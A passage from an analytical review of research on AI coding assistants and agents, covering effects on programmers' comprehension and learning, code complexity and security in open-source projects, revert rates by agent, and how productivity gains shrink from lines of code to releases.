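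This experiment comes close to comparing snippets with delegation, but the chatbot gave much less help than an ordinary assistant such as Copilot, which can read the open file and write a whole function to fit it. The chatbot group wrote more of the game by hand than most users of snippets would, so the gap probably overstates what a programmer loses by moving from completions to an agent. But Aider's users saw every edit and each prompted it about six times. Someone who gets a single finished change from an asynchronous agent might understand even less.

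### Better starting code, weaker understanding

Students then had 20 minutes to extend their own game, and all of them had to use the chatbot. They had to add a reset button and a way to win by taking all four corners, and colour the symbols. The agent group had submitted more accurate games sooner, so they started with better code. Even so, they met only about 4 percentage points more of the new requirements, with a 95% interval from 16 points fewer to 24 more. This is not good evidence of a gain, though it can't rule out a sizeable one.

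Balepur and colleagues explain this with a model that divides the agent's effect on the extension into separate paths:

```
better starting code     +17.7 points
weaker comprehension     −20.4 points
everything else           +6.5 points
total                     +3.8 points
```

Suppose a student's game already detects a full row correctly. Adding the corner rule to the function that does this is easier than writing the detection from scratch, but she first has to find that function and understand how it decides that the game is over. In the model, agent users gained from having better code but lost roughly as much from knowing it less well.

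The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Students were randomly assigned a tool, but their understanding of the code wasn't randomized, so those who understood more may simply have been better programmers. The 12-question background quiz only partly corrects for that. Agent users also had to switch to an unfamiliar tool after a five-minute warm-up, while the others had already used the chatbot for most of an hour. The agent users' JavaScript files were also about 50% longer, averaging 125 lines against 83.

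Agent users rated their understanding lower, as OpenHands users had in Chen and colleagues' study, but students still preferred the agent. Even the chatbot group rated the agent 3.9 out of 5 as a tool for new tasks, compared with 2.7 for the chatbot. Being able to switch between them scored 4.1. One student asked, "What's the point of learning all this", if AI can build the game anyway, which is a reasonable question about a game that nobody will maintain.

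### Learning an unfamiliar library

A student who forgets how her own game works can still have learned some JavaScript. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this kind of learning in a randomized trial that Shen ran through Anthropic's fellowship programme. All 52 participants wrote Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for asynchronous programming, in which a program works on other jobs while it waits for one to finish.

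Participants had 35 minutes for two short tasks, such as writing a timer that prints every second while other functions run. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution to either task. Everyone could search the web. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code that uses it and finding errors. According to Anthropic, the researchers had told participants about the quiz but encouraged them to work as quickly as possible. In two early pilots, between a quarter and a third of the no-AI group used AI anyway, so the researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings.

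The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz (*d* = 0.74, *p* = 0.01). That is about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin give the gap as 17%, and Anthropic reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had coded for at least seven years. The AI group scored lower at every level of experience.

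People with AI were about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.39). The average may understate the benefit, since four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished.

The gap between the groups was widest on debugging questions. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group, and many of the extra errors came from misusing Trio. Shen and Tamkin think people learned from having to fix these errors. They also used the recordings to group the AI users by how they had worked with the assistant.

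| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then delegated | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

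The groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so those who asked follow-up questions may have been more curious or more able to begin with. Still, the pattern fits the idea that engagement matters more than who writes the code. The nine participants who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored about the same on the quiz as the nine who pasted it.

The trial compared a chat assistant with no AI, and participants could ask the assistant for one function or a whole task, so it didn't directly compare snippets with delegation. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further because they need even less from the user. They expect the same of autocomplete, which doesn't require the programmer to put a question into words. If they are right, keeping snippets small isn't enough to protect learning.

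Goedecke, in *How does AI impact skill formation?*, accepts that delegating a task teaches a programmer less, but objects to two inferences from the trial. He points out that AI users were about 25% faster if those who retyped the AI's code are left out. That figure fairly describes people who paste, but it compares a selected part of one group with the whole of the other. He also argues that someone who learns less from each task may still learn more overall by doing more tasks. If she learns 75% as much per task, she needs to do a third more tasks to learn the same amount. The AI users' average quiz score was about 75% of the other group's, but the time they saved would have allowed only about 9% more tasks. A newer model might save enough time to make up the difference, although the tenth similar task probably teaches less than the first.

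### The evidence for each claim

There is fairly good evidence that delegating code to an assistant lowers understanding of that code. The board-game experiment supports this, as does *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026), which used a measure closer to a reviewer's work. In that study, 35 students, academics and developers wrote one short Java method alone and another with a chat assistant, then searched both for planted errors. They found 11% more of the errors in the code they had written alone and finished searching it 20% faster. The loss of comprehension was significant among those who relied heavily on the chat and engaged little with the task.

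Other small experiments found no such loss. In *Faster but Not Wiser* (Qiao, Shihab and colleagues, 2025), 15 graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application, first without Copilot and then with it. They did much better on the tasks with Copilot, and their comprehension scores hardly changed (*p* = 0.59). But they had already spent half an hour in the same codebase before using Copilot, which could have hidden a loss. Students with higher comprehension looked back at code they had just written far more often than the others. Oertel and colleagues also cite a study of 21 people that found no major difference in comprehension with and without AI.

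None of these experiments cleanly separates the effects of small pieces of code from those of large ones. *The Effects of GitHub Copilot on Computing Students' Programming Effectiveness* (2025) reports that students who adopted Copilot's code in smaller pieces tended to do better than those who accepted its suggestions whole. That result is about success at the task, not understanding, and stronger students may have been more likely to choose smaller pieces.

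The main evidence for slower learning is Shen and Tamkin's trial. It used random assignment and found a substantial gap, but it covered one library, Trio, and about an hour of each participant's time. Nobody retested the participants a month later or after they had used Trio in a real job.

The claim that AI erodes existing skill has the least support. *Agents That Teach* (2026) cites the Trio trial as evidence of erosion, and Shen and Tamkin also use that word, but the participants had never used Trio, so they had no skill with it to lose. To detect erosion, researchers would have to test the same programmers without AI before and after a long period of using it. A roughly similar study in medicine found that experienced endoscopists detected growths in 28.4% of unassisted colonoscopies before AI came into routine use and 22.4% afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) calls this result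 contested because the study covered only 19 doctors and the patients in the two periods differed. For software engineering, the same paper finds only industry data and self-reports.

One such survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), suggests how skills might fade. Respondents said that with AI they read less documentation, stepped through code with a debugger less often, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. Yet they reported finding and fixing bugs about as much as before. They may be getting less practice at understanding code while still getting practice at fixing it.

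### What a reviewer needs to know

A loss of understanding matters because whoever approves an agent's change has to judge the design as well as the individual lines of code. In the sign-up example, an agent might put the email check only in the visitor's browser. The form then rejects bad addresses and every test passes, but anyone who sends data straight to the server skips the check. A reviewer will notice the problem only if she knows how sign-ups reach the server.

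A programmer also needs to understand the code when something fails. If people with a plus sign in their email address complain, she can fix the problem in a minute if she remembers the pattern. If she has never read it, she can ask the agent, which will often fix it correctly. But if the agent keeps changing the wrong file, she has to work out the program herself while users wait. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) describes interviews in which developers said AI tools made work easier at first and harder later, when they had to debug code they hadn't written.

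Programmers also need this knowledge to judge the next change. If the agent proposes to reuse the email check on the login page, the diff is short and tidy, but it would lock out existing customers whose addresses the pattern rejects. Somebody has to know that such customers exist. Plans and tests, which the Bun port relied on heavily, can prevent some of these mistakes, but a person still has to decide what they should cover.

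Researchers call this lack of understanding cognitive debt, because the team saves time now but may need it later to figure out its own software. This debt can build up even when the code is good. *Echoes of AI* (2025) found no sign that AI assistance made code harder to maintain, but warned that developers could end up with a shallow understanding of it.

### Explanations, simpler code and better tools

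Programmers have always worked on code that other people wrote, relying on documentation, readable code and colleagues who can answer questions. An agent could supply much of this. It can explain any function whenever asked, which the original author often can't.

The experiments give this reply mixed support. An explanation helps only programmers who read it and compare it with the code. In the Trio trial, people who asked for explanations scored well. In the board-game experiment, Aider summarised every edit, but its users still understood less. The six students who asked it to explain the codebase averaged 64% on comprehension, slightly below those who pasted in the requirements, although the six may have asked because they were already lost.

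Simpler code may also help. Agent users whose JavaScript files were shorter and had fewer comments understood those files better, though some students said comments made it easy to see where a new feature should go. One of them added that not having fully reviewed the code made the rest harder to follow. The seven students who accepted edits file by file averaged 78%, compared with 62% for the six who let edits through by sending another prompt. But those seven had also known more at the start, and their average was still below the chatbot group's.

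Agents could also ask more of their users. Balepur and colleagues suggest that when a user pastes in a task description, an agent might nudge them to review the code and restate the request in technical terms. Anthropic points to the learning modes in Claude Code and ChatGPT, which neither experiment tested. Telling users to expect a test may also help. Oertel and colleagues describe experiments outside programming in which people who stored information externally remembered less of it, unless they knew a memory test was coming. Shen and Tamkin's participants knew about their quiz, but the AI group still did worse, perhaps because they were also trying to finish quickly.

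Goedecke suggests that engineers may eventually have to set aside about 20% of their time to study their codebase, much as doctors take courses outside their daily work. An engineer who did this would need to do the rest of her work 25% faster to keep her output the same.

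## Open-source projects that adopted assistants or agents

The experiments on understanding lasted an hour or two, which is too short to see what happens to a codebase as generated changes pile up. Public projects on GitHub keep a dated record of every change, so researchers can follow the same project before and after it adopted an agent. But the projects chose their own tools, so the main difficulty is estimating what would have happened without the agent.

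### Finding agents in public projects

Pull requests from agents usually carry a recognisable label. In *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025) used these labels to build AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot's agent, Cursor and Claude Code. They searched GitHub for branch names beginning with `codex/` or `cursor/`, for Devin's own account, and for the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026) describes a later version of the dataset, with 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 projects, collected up to 1 August 2025.

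Completions leave no such label, so a pull request that a developer opens under her own name counts as human work even if she accepted Copilot's suggestions throughout. In studies built on AIDev, "human" therefore means "no visible sign of an agent", and some of the code they count as human certainly came from a model.

Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, used AIDev to study what happens to a whole project after it adopts an agent. They dated adoption to the month of the project's first agent pull request. Because AIDev's coverage starts in December 2024, when some agents were already in use, they checked every pull request from January 2024 to November 2025 and found several that the dataset had missed or mislabelled. They kept projects with at least ten stars (GitHub bookmarks) and at least ten agent pull requests.

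They then split the projects by earlier use of AI. In 401 "agent-first" projects, they found no trace of an AI code editor at any time. Another 117 already contained configuration files for Copilot, Cursor or Windsurf before the first agent pull request. Agent-first projects were much less popular, with a median of 68 stars against 423. Some of their developers had probably used completions or a chatbot without leaving a file behind, so these projects may not all have been new to AI.

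### Estimating what would have happened anyway

Agarwal and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in projects that adopted an agent with the change over the same months in projects that had not. A simple before-and-after comparison would include the effects of everything else that changed in 2025. Suppose a project averaged 80 commits a month before it adopted an agent in May, and made 130 in July. If similar projects without agents were 25% busier in July, this one would probably have made 100 anyway. The estimated effect of the agent is then 30%, compared with a raw increase of about 63%.

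The projects adopted agents at different times, which makes the design "staggered". A project that adopted in July can serve as a comparison for one that adopted in May, but only until July. To respect this, the researchers fitted a model using only the months in which a project had no agent:

```
log Y = project's usual level + month's general level + controls + error
```

*Y* is an outcome such as the number of commits, and the controls include the project's age, size and number of contributors. The model then predicts each adopter's outcome in later months without the agent. The estimated effect is the average gap between the actual and predicted outcomes.

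This works only if adopters and comparison projects would have followed parallel trends without the agent. Nobody can observe that, but good matching makes it more plausible. Agarwal and colleagues matched each adopter with up to three projects in the same programming language that had a similar estimated chance of adopting, based on past activity. Close matches were probably scarce. The model that estimated those chances distinguished adopters from other projects very well (it scored 0.92 to 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), which implies that few other projects closely resembled the adopters. The 117 projects with AI editors shared only 73 comparison projects.

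The method follows an earlier study of Cursor, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025). That study compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025, with 1,380 that didn't. It dated adoption to the first commit of a Cursor instructions file. During that period Cursor moved from editing several files on request to running an agent by default, so the study covers a mix of ways of working.

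### More code at first, and more complicated code

Both studies measured quality with SonarQube, a static-analysis tool that inspects code without running it. SonarQube counts warnings about possible bugs, security problems and code that is hard to maintain. It also scores how hard the code is to follow. This score, called cognitive complexity, rises with branches, loops and nesting. The table gives the average change after adoption, with 95% intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

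| Outcome | Agent, no earlier AI editor | Agent, after an AI editor | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +36% (23% to 51%) | +3% (−14% to 23%) | +3% (−6% to 12%) |
| Lines added per month | +77% (44% to 116%) | −6% (−35% to 36%) | +29% (4% to 58%) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +18% (7% to 29%) | +19% (−5% to 49%) | +30% (18% to 44%) |
| Cognitive complexity | +35% (20% to 51%) | +43% (14% to 79%) | +42% (27% to 57%) |

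Agents sped up agent-first projects but had no clear effect on the speed of projects that already used AI editors. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant for both commits and lines. Complexity rose in both groups. Agarwal and colleagues report that warnings did too, but the estimate for projects with AI editors is compatible with no change.

Gains were larger just after adoption than on average. In the month of adoption, agent-first projects made 111% more commits and added 216% more lines than predicted, and for the next six months they kept adding 49% to 109% more lines. Projects with AI editors made 16% to 28% more commits than predicted for about three months, but by the sixth month they made 35% fewer commits and added 61% fewer lines than predicted. Cursor adopters added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain disappeared after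 two months.

Part of the burst comes from how the researchers date adoption. A project's first agent pull request can only come in a month when someone is working on the project. A maintainer with a free month may try an agent and also write a lot of code herself. The ten-pull-request minimum adds to the problem because it excludes projects that tried an agent and then became inactive, while the comparison projects had no such minimum. Neither point explains why projects with AI editors gained so little, since the same rules applied to them.

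Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the projects with AI editors had already made their gains from AI and had more reviewing and coordination to do. They also report that these projects had a median of 740 pull requests, against 122 in the agent-first group. A busy project may be unable to absorb an agent's work quickly, whatever its developers used before, and the study can't separate this explanation from the first.

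In these projects, complexity was already significantly above the prediction two months before the first agent pull request, so the AI editor, or whatever led the projects to try both tools, may have caused some of the 43% rise. Agarwal and colleagues call such early differences "concerning", though not widespread enough to show that the trends had already diverged.

### Why the Cursor projects slowed down again

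A growing codebase collects more warnings and more complexity even if the new code is no worse than the old. He et al. tried to separate growth from quality with a second model that tracks code size, development speed and quality each month. After accounting for growth, they found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher. This evidence suggests that Cursor mostly caused projects to accumulate ordinary problems faster and also made the code somewhat harder to follow.

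The second model also links higher complexity and more warnings to fewer lines added in the following month. This supports the usual account of technical debt, in which shortcuts in code slow later work. But the effect is too small to explain the slowdown on its own. By the model's estimates, complexity would have to grow several times over to cancel the gain from Cursor, but it grew by 42%.

He and colleagues think many developers tried Cursor with enthusiasm, grew frustrated and stopped. The researchers couldn't see who was still using it, but output remained higher in months when someone edited the Cursor instruction file. Quality problems were also larger where use seemed heavier, such as in projects where the people who had edited that file made at least 80% of the commits. One would expect this pattern if Cursor caused the extra complexity, but people who use a tool heavily may also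 write different software.

Instruction files might limit the damage. They tell an agent about a project's conventions, such as how to name things or which library to use. In *A Few Pages of Markdown*, Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) re-examined the agent-adoption data to compare agent-first projects with and without such files. Both groups got faster after adoption, but complexity rose by 53% in projects without the files and by 27% in projects with them.

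Teams that write down their conventions are probably more careful in other ways too, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues present the result only as a hypothesis. The Cursor study gives a reason to doubt it, because complexity rose by 42% even though every adopter had committed an instruction file, which is how He and colleagues identified them. In a separate set of company projects, developers never changed about three-quarters of such files after first committing them, so many may have been out of date.

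### Ninety days after the merge

The adoption studies measure whole projects, so they can't show whether the extra warnings are in the agent's code or in someone else's. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) examines individual changes. It covers 37,623 pull requests opened between December 2024 and July 2025 in projects with more than 100 stars. AIDev's five agents opened 33,596 of them, and people opened 4,027. For 26,283 merged pull requests, Kraishan also checked what happened to the code over the next 90 days.

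Of the pull requests whose code Kraishan could scan, 2.9% of those by agents and 4.6% of those by people contained a security smell, a pattern that often signals a vulnerability. The agents did better mainly because they less often left passwords or access keys in the code (0.9% against 2.2%) or used commands that run text as code. None of the agents needed more follow-up work per changed line than people did.

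The follow-up measure favours large changes, however. It counts later commits to the file that the pull request changed most, then divides by the number of lines in the whole pull request. The median pull request was 52 lines for people and 495 for Claude Code, so one later commit works out at 1.9 per 100 lines for people and 0.2 for Claude Code. This may account for much of why Claude Code had by far the lowest rate of follow-up work per line. The raw counts are more reassuring. Files changed by Copilot's agent had less later activity than files changed by people, and files changed by Codex had only slightly more.

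Reverts differed much more from one agent to another.

| Author | Merged pull requests followed | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| People | about 3,000 | 11.5% |
| Copilot agent | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin have revert rates that differ clearly from people's. Codex also supplied about three-quarters of the merged agent pull requests, so it heavily influences any overall figure. The five agents together have a revert rate of about 7.7%, but without Codex it is about 13%. These rates are approximate because Kraishan looked for commit messages that mention a revert, which can miss rewrites not described as reverts and may count a revert of some other change to the same file.

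This table is a poor basis for ranking the agents because they did different jobs. According to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), Copilot's agent works on issues that a maintainer has assigned to it, while Devin takes requests through Slack or a web page and can choose tasks itself. Kraishan had no information about how hard the tasks were. Only 29% of the agents' pull requests came from the 810 projects that supplied the human ones, so the agents' lower smell rate may partly reflect the projects they worked in.

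### Recorded sessions with agents

A pull request shows the finished change but not how the developer and the agent arrived at it. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected whole sessions from developers who had installed Entire, an open-source tool that records conversations with coding agents and links them to commits. They first released the dataset in April 2026, and by September it held almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public projects. About 69% of the sessions were with Claude Code.

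Baumann and colleagues sort sessions by who wrote the committed code. They call a session "vibe coding" if the agent wrote at least 99% of the lines. Unlike the usual meaning, this includes sessions in which the developer read every line but changed none. In "human-only" sessions the agent wrote none of the committed code, though it may have explained existing code or tracked down a bug.

| Type of session | Share of sessions | Agent's lines that reached a commit | Model cost per 100 committed lines | Minutes per 100 committed lines |
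|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 25% | n/a | $1.33 | 7.6 |
| Collaborative | 34% | 56% | $0.92 | 5.5 |
| Vibe coding | 41% | 65% | $2.71 | 10.7 |

Vibe coding grew from under 20% of sessions in February to over 50% in recent months. Some of that growth may come from new users, since the number of projects more than tripled between April and September. Across all sessions, 59.4% of the lines that agents wrote reached a commit, up from 44.3% in the April data. Users deleted most of the rest. The true share is probably lower, because Entire doesn't capture sessions in which the developer discards all the code.

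More of the agent's code survived in vibe-coding sessions, either because it was better or because fewer people checked it closely. Users still corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts, and did so about as often in vibe-coding sessions as in the others. A language model assigned these labels, and it agreed with human judges on whether a prompt was pushback only 79% of the time. Claude Code, the only agent included in this measure, stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns.

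Collaborative sessions cost the least per committed line, about a third as much as vibe coding. Baumann and colleagues suggest that human guidance helps agents work more economically. But the comparison counts lines that the programmer typed herself, which add no model fees. If an agent spends $2 writing 100 lines and she adds another 100, the cost per 100 committed lines drops to $1 without any improvement in the agent's work. The time figures are similarly incomplete because they leave out coding before and after the session. The figures also cover only the 48% of sessions that the researchers could match cleanly to commits.

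### Two opposite answers on security

Baumann and colleagues ran Semgrep, another static-analysis tool, on each project before and after every commit and counted the new security findings in the changed files. Vibe-coded commits introduced 0.47 findings per 1,000 added lines, about 3.8 times the human-only rate of 0.12. Collaborative commits introduced 0.15, close to the human-only rate. These results are closer to those of the controlled tests, in which agents often wrote working but vulnerable code, than to Kraishan's finding that agents' pull requests contained fewer smells.

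The two studies looked for different things. Kraishan used fixed text patterns to search for eight kinds of weakness in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript. The other study used Semgrep, which covers more languages and has many more rules, and a single rule produced a third of its findings. That rule flags projects whose automated builds run someone else's tool by a movable label, such as "version 4", instead of pinning one exact copy. An attacker who took over the tool could move the label to malicious code. Kraishan didn't scan the configuration files that contain this setting. Much of the agents' advantage in Kraishan's count came from leaked passwords, the category where people did worst.

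The two studies also use different denominators. Kraishan's main figure is the share of pull requests with at least one smell, while SWE-chat's is the number of findings per line. Suppose one 500-line change contains one flaw, and ten 50-line changes contain a total of one flaw. Both sets have the same number of flaws per line, but 100% of the large changes are flawed and only 10% of the small ones. When Kraishan counted smells per line, the differences between agents and people were negligible.

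The same projects can look better or worse depending on whether flaws are counted in total or relative to the amount of code. *Mining Architectural Quality Under Agentic AI Adoption* (2026) found that the density of design flaws in Java projects fell by 6.7% after the projects adopted agents. The number of flaws had hardly changed, but the amount of code had grown by 12.8%.

The line counts behind SWE-chat's rates look odd. The overall rate is 0.13 findings per 1,000 lines, barely above the human-only rate. If that figure pools all added lines, vibe-coded commits supplied at most about 6% of them, although 41% of sessions were vibe coding, so the human-only commits must have been far larger. Some may have added generated files or copied libraries, which bring in thousands of lines and few findings and would make human-written code look safer than it is. Baumann and colleagues also give no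 confidence intervals for the rates, so the 3.8 figure is better read as a sign of higher risk than as a measurement of it.

The two studies also covered different code and different people. Kraishan studied pull requests to fairly popular projects, where authors expect someone else to review the change, although the security scan included some that nobody merged. SWE-chat covers commits by early users of a new tool, and many of these commits may never have had a second reader. Of the commits, 16% came from sessions on Entire's own codebase. Most of Kraishan's agent pull requests came from Codex in 2025, while Claude Code dominates SWE-chat. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code had the highest share of pull requests with a smell, at 9.5%, but its pull requests were also by far the longest.

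Both results can therefore be true. Pull requests from agents to established projects may leak fewer passwords than human ones, while commits that an agent writes almost alone in smaller projects introduce more problems per line. Testing this would require running the same detector on both kinds of code and comparing changes of similar size.

### What the project records leave out

The adoption studies can't rule out that something else led projects both to adopt an agent and to change in the ways measured. For example, a team might decide in May to build a mobile version of its program and start using an agent for the job. Commits, lines and complexity would all rise from May onwards, but they would have risen without the agent too, though perhaps more slowly. Comparing the project with one that has the same history but no such plan can't correct for this, because matching uses data from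 before adoption, and the plan didn't affect that data until the work began.

GitHub also doesn't record how long anyone worked. A project that makes 36% more commits after adopting an agent may have become more productive, or its maintainers may have worked longer hours because they enjoyed the work more. METR's trials could distinguish these explanations because developers reported their time on each task. SonarQube's warnings are also an imperfect measure, since many never lead to a fault that a user notices.

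None of these datasets contains a group that used only snippets. Projects with AI editors come closest, but their configuration files don't show whether programmers accepted single lines or asked for changes to twenty files at once. SWE-chat counts a session as collaborative whether the programmer replaced 2% of the agent's code or wrote most of the code herself. The low rate of security findings in collaborative sessions is therefore only weak evidence that working in small pieces makes code safer.

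## From written code to released software

Lines, commits and pull requests are steps towards a program that people can use. Somebody still has to review each change, merge it and publish a new version, and faster writing doesn't necessarily speed up those tasks. Demirer and colleagues traced the work of more than 100,000 GitHub developers from lines of code to releases, with separate estimates for autocomplete, synchronous agents and asynchronous agents. They could therefore compare snippets with delegated generation at each stage, which the studies of open-source projects couldn't do because completions leave no visible trace.

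### Controls from a year earlier

The researchers needed the date each developer started using a tool. For autocomplete, they used the start of a Copilot subscription in the second half of 2022, when completion was Copilot's only AI feature. For synchronous agents, they used the first use of Copilot's agent mode recorded by Microsoft, or the first commit to a `CLAUDE.md` file, which holds instructions for Claude Code. For asynchronous agents, they used the developer's first pull request from Copilot's agent or Codex.

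People often try a new tool when they are starting a burst of work, so comparing adopters with randomly chosen developers would exaggerate the tool's effect. The researchers matched each adopter with someone who never adopted any of the tools and had been active at the same time of year, one year earlier. For most of the agents, being active meant opening a pull request on the same calendar date. From these candidates, the researchers chose the developer whose number of commits over the previous 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

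They went back a year because a developer who seemed not to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately. People who still hadn't adopted it by then may also have been less active in other ways. But the estimate also includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two years, such as better chatbots.

The method is difference-in-differences, as in the open-source studies, but here it measures each person's later output as a percentage of their own earlier average. If an adopter's commits rise to 225% of her earlier average and her match's commits rise to 110% of theirs, the effect for this pair is 115 percentage points.

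The main results cover weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, because the first weeks involve a lot of experimentation. Autocomplete users made 61% more commits in weeks 1 to 10, but 36% more in weeks 21 to 30. The agent data stop at the beginning of February 2026, so the later weeks include only people who had adopted an agent by early September 2025.

### Where the gains shrink

The table shows the average change in weekly output, with standard errors in parentheses.

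| Output | Autocomplete | Synchronous agents | Asynchronous agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | +228.2% (17.6) | +741.3% (19.2) | +658.3% (74.7) |
| Files touched | +50.8% (4.5) | +187.0% (4.3) | +52.4% (3.7) |
| Commits | +35.9% (2.9) | +109.1% (2.7) | +33.6% (2.1) |
| Pull requests | +11.0% (2.7) | +65.5% (2.3) | +71.8% (5.6) |
| Projects touched | +13.6% (1.7) | +25.5% (1.0) | +13.8% (0.4) |
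| Releases | +10.2% (4.1) | +20.3% (2.6) | No estimate |

Autocomplete users changed more than three times as many lines, but their releases rose by only about 10% (95% interval 2% to 18%). Users of synchronous agents changed more than eight times as many lines, and their releases rose by about 20% (15% to 25%). The difference between the two increases in releases is about 10 percentage points, with an interval of roughly 1 to 20 if the estimates are independent. Agents probably lead to more releases than autocomplete, but the advantage is far smaller than the commit counts suggest.

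The asynchronous column, by contrast, counts only what the agent produced, as a percentage of the developer's earlier output, and has no control group. Agents' commits came to about a third of the developer's earlier number, but she might otherwise have done some of that work by hand. Changes in her own commits go into the synchronous column, on the assumption that an asynchronous agent affects output only through the code it writes. That assumption is doubtful, since the agent could take over some of her work or free her to do more. The percentage is higher for pull requests than for commits because agents open pull requests themselves. They can't publish releases, so the column has no figure for releases.

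The paper's headline figures, 180% more commits and 30% more releases, are the sums of these columns. Nobody's output was measured before and after adopting all three kinds of tool, and the autocomplete figures come from different people in a different year.

The combined release figure for synchronous agents also averages over large differences between products. Releases rose by 29% among Claude Code adopters, but by only 1% with Copilot's agent mode and 0.2% with Codex, and neither of the last two increases is distinguishable from zero. The combined figure also includes people who adopted Copilot's asynchronous agent, for whom the results table has no separate release estimate. If the combined figure weights every developer equally, releases among the asynchronous agent's adopters must have risen by about 28%.

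### The pass-through formula

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort:

```
y = [α·x^ρ + (1 − α)·e^ρ]^(1/ρ),   where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ
```

For pull requests, *x* is the supply of commits, *e* is the effort of assembling and checking them, and *y* is the number of finished pull requests. The weight *α* sets the relative importance of the two inputs. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When *σ* is close to zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels. When it is above 1, plentiful code can largely replace human effort.

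Suppose a tool multiplies *x* by *A* and human effort stays the same. Dividing the new output by the old gives the gain *G*:

```
G = [θ·A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)
```

Here *θ* is the share of the bracketed expression in the first formula that came from *x* before the change. For small changes, a 1% rise in the previous stage's output raises this stage's output by *θ*%.

With *σ* = 0.25, *ρ* is −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, and 3.28^−3 is about 0.028. With an illustrative *θ* of 0.5, the bracket comes to 0.514 and *G* is 0.514^(−1/3), or 1.25, so the next stage produces 25% more. Multiplying the code by 8.41, as synchronous agents did, raises the gain only to 26%. With unlimited code, *A*^−3 falls to zero and *G* is 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, so the gain is still 26%. This ceiling depends heavily on *σ*. At *σ* = 0.5 the next stage could double its output, and at 0.75 it could produce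 eight times its original output.

The researchers fitted the formula to the autocomplete results because autocomplete directly affects only the writing of code. The best fit was *θ* ≈ 0.75 and *σ* ≈ 0.25. With these values, unlimited code could raise the next stage's output by at most 59%. The quantity 1 − *G*^−3 shrinks to three-quarters of its size at each stage, so over the five stages from a line of code to a release, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9.5%.

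| Stage | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, formula | Synchronous agents, measured | Synchronous agents, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | +51% | +54% | +187% | +58% |
| Commits | +36% | +30% | +109% | +32% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +19% | +65% | +20% |
| Projects | +14% | +13% | +26% | +13% |
| Releases | +10% | +9% | +20% | +9% |

The formula's figures for synchronous agents assume that the agents help only with writing code. The measured gains are much larger at every stage, and the 20% rise in releases is about twice the ceiling. If the model is right, these agents must also help with later work, for example by editing several files together or summarising changes for a reviewer. Late-stage help has a large effect in this model, where a tool that directly produced 20% more pull requests would raise releases by about 9%, as much as one that multiplied lines of code by eight.

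The model holds human effort fixed at every later stage, although a programmer who saves an hour of typing could spend it on review. Demirer and colleagues call their production function "highly stylized" and describe its evidence on *σ* as suggestive.

The low value of *σ* also depends heavily on the steep drop from lines to files. Lines are the weakest of the six measures because AI tools often write longer code for the same job. The researchers reply that autocomplete users accept or reject each suggestion, but they can still accept code that is longer than necessary.

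If the calculation starts from files instead, *σ* = 1 with *θ* = 0.65 fits the remaining four stages about as well. It predicts gains of 31%, 19%, 12% and 8%; the measured gains were 36%, 11%, 14% and 10%. At *σ* = 1 the formula becomes *G* = *A*^*θ*, which has no upper limit. The measurements are therefore good evidence that gains shrink on the way to a release, but much weaker evidence that unlimited code would achieve almost nothing.

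### Who the developers were and what counts as a release

Differences in how active developers were before adoption can't explain most of the agents' advantage over autocomplete. Autocomplete adopters initially averaged about 18 commits a week, compared with 6 for agent adopters, and less active developers gained more from every kind of tool. But the most active quarter of each group averaged more than 20 commits a week, and their commits rose by 21% with autocomplete and 62% with synchronous agents.

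Better models could explain some of the difference. Among people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks, the gain in commits rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The 2022 autocomplete users had the same model throughout, and their gain didn't grow. So the comparison is between an old model offering snippets and newer models acting as agents.

The percentages are averages of each developer's gain, so they can be much larger than the growth in total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output grows by only 11%.

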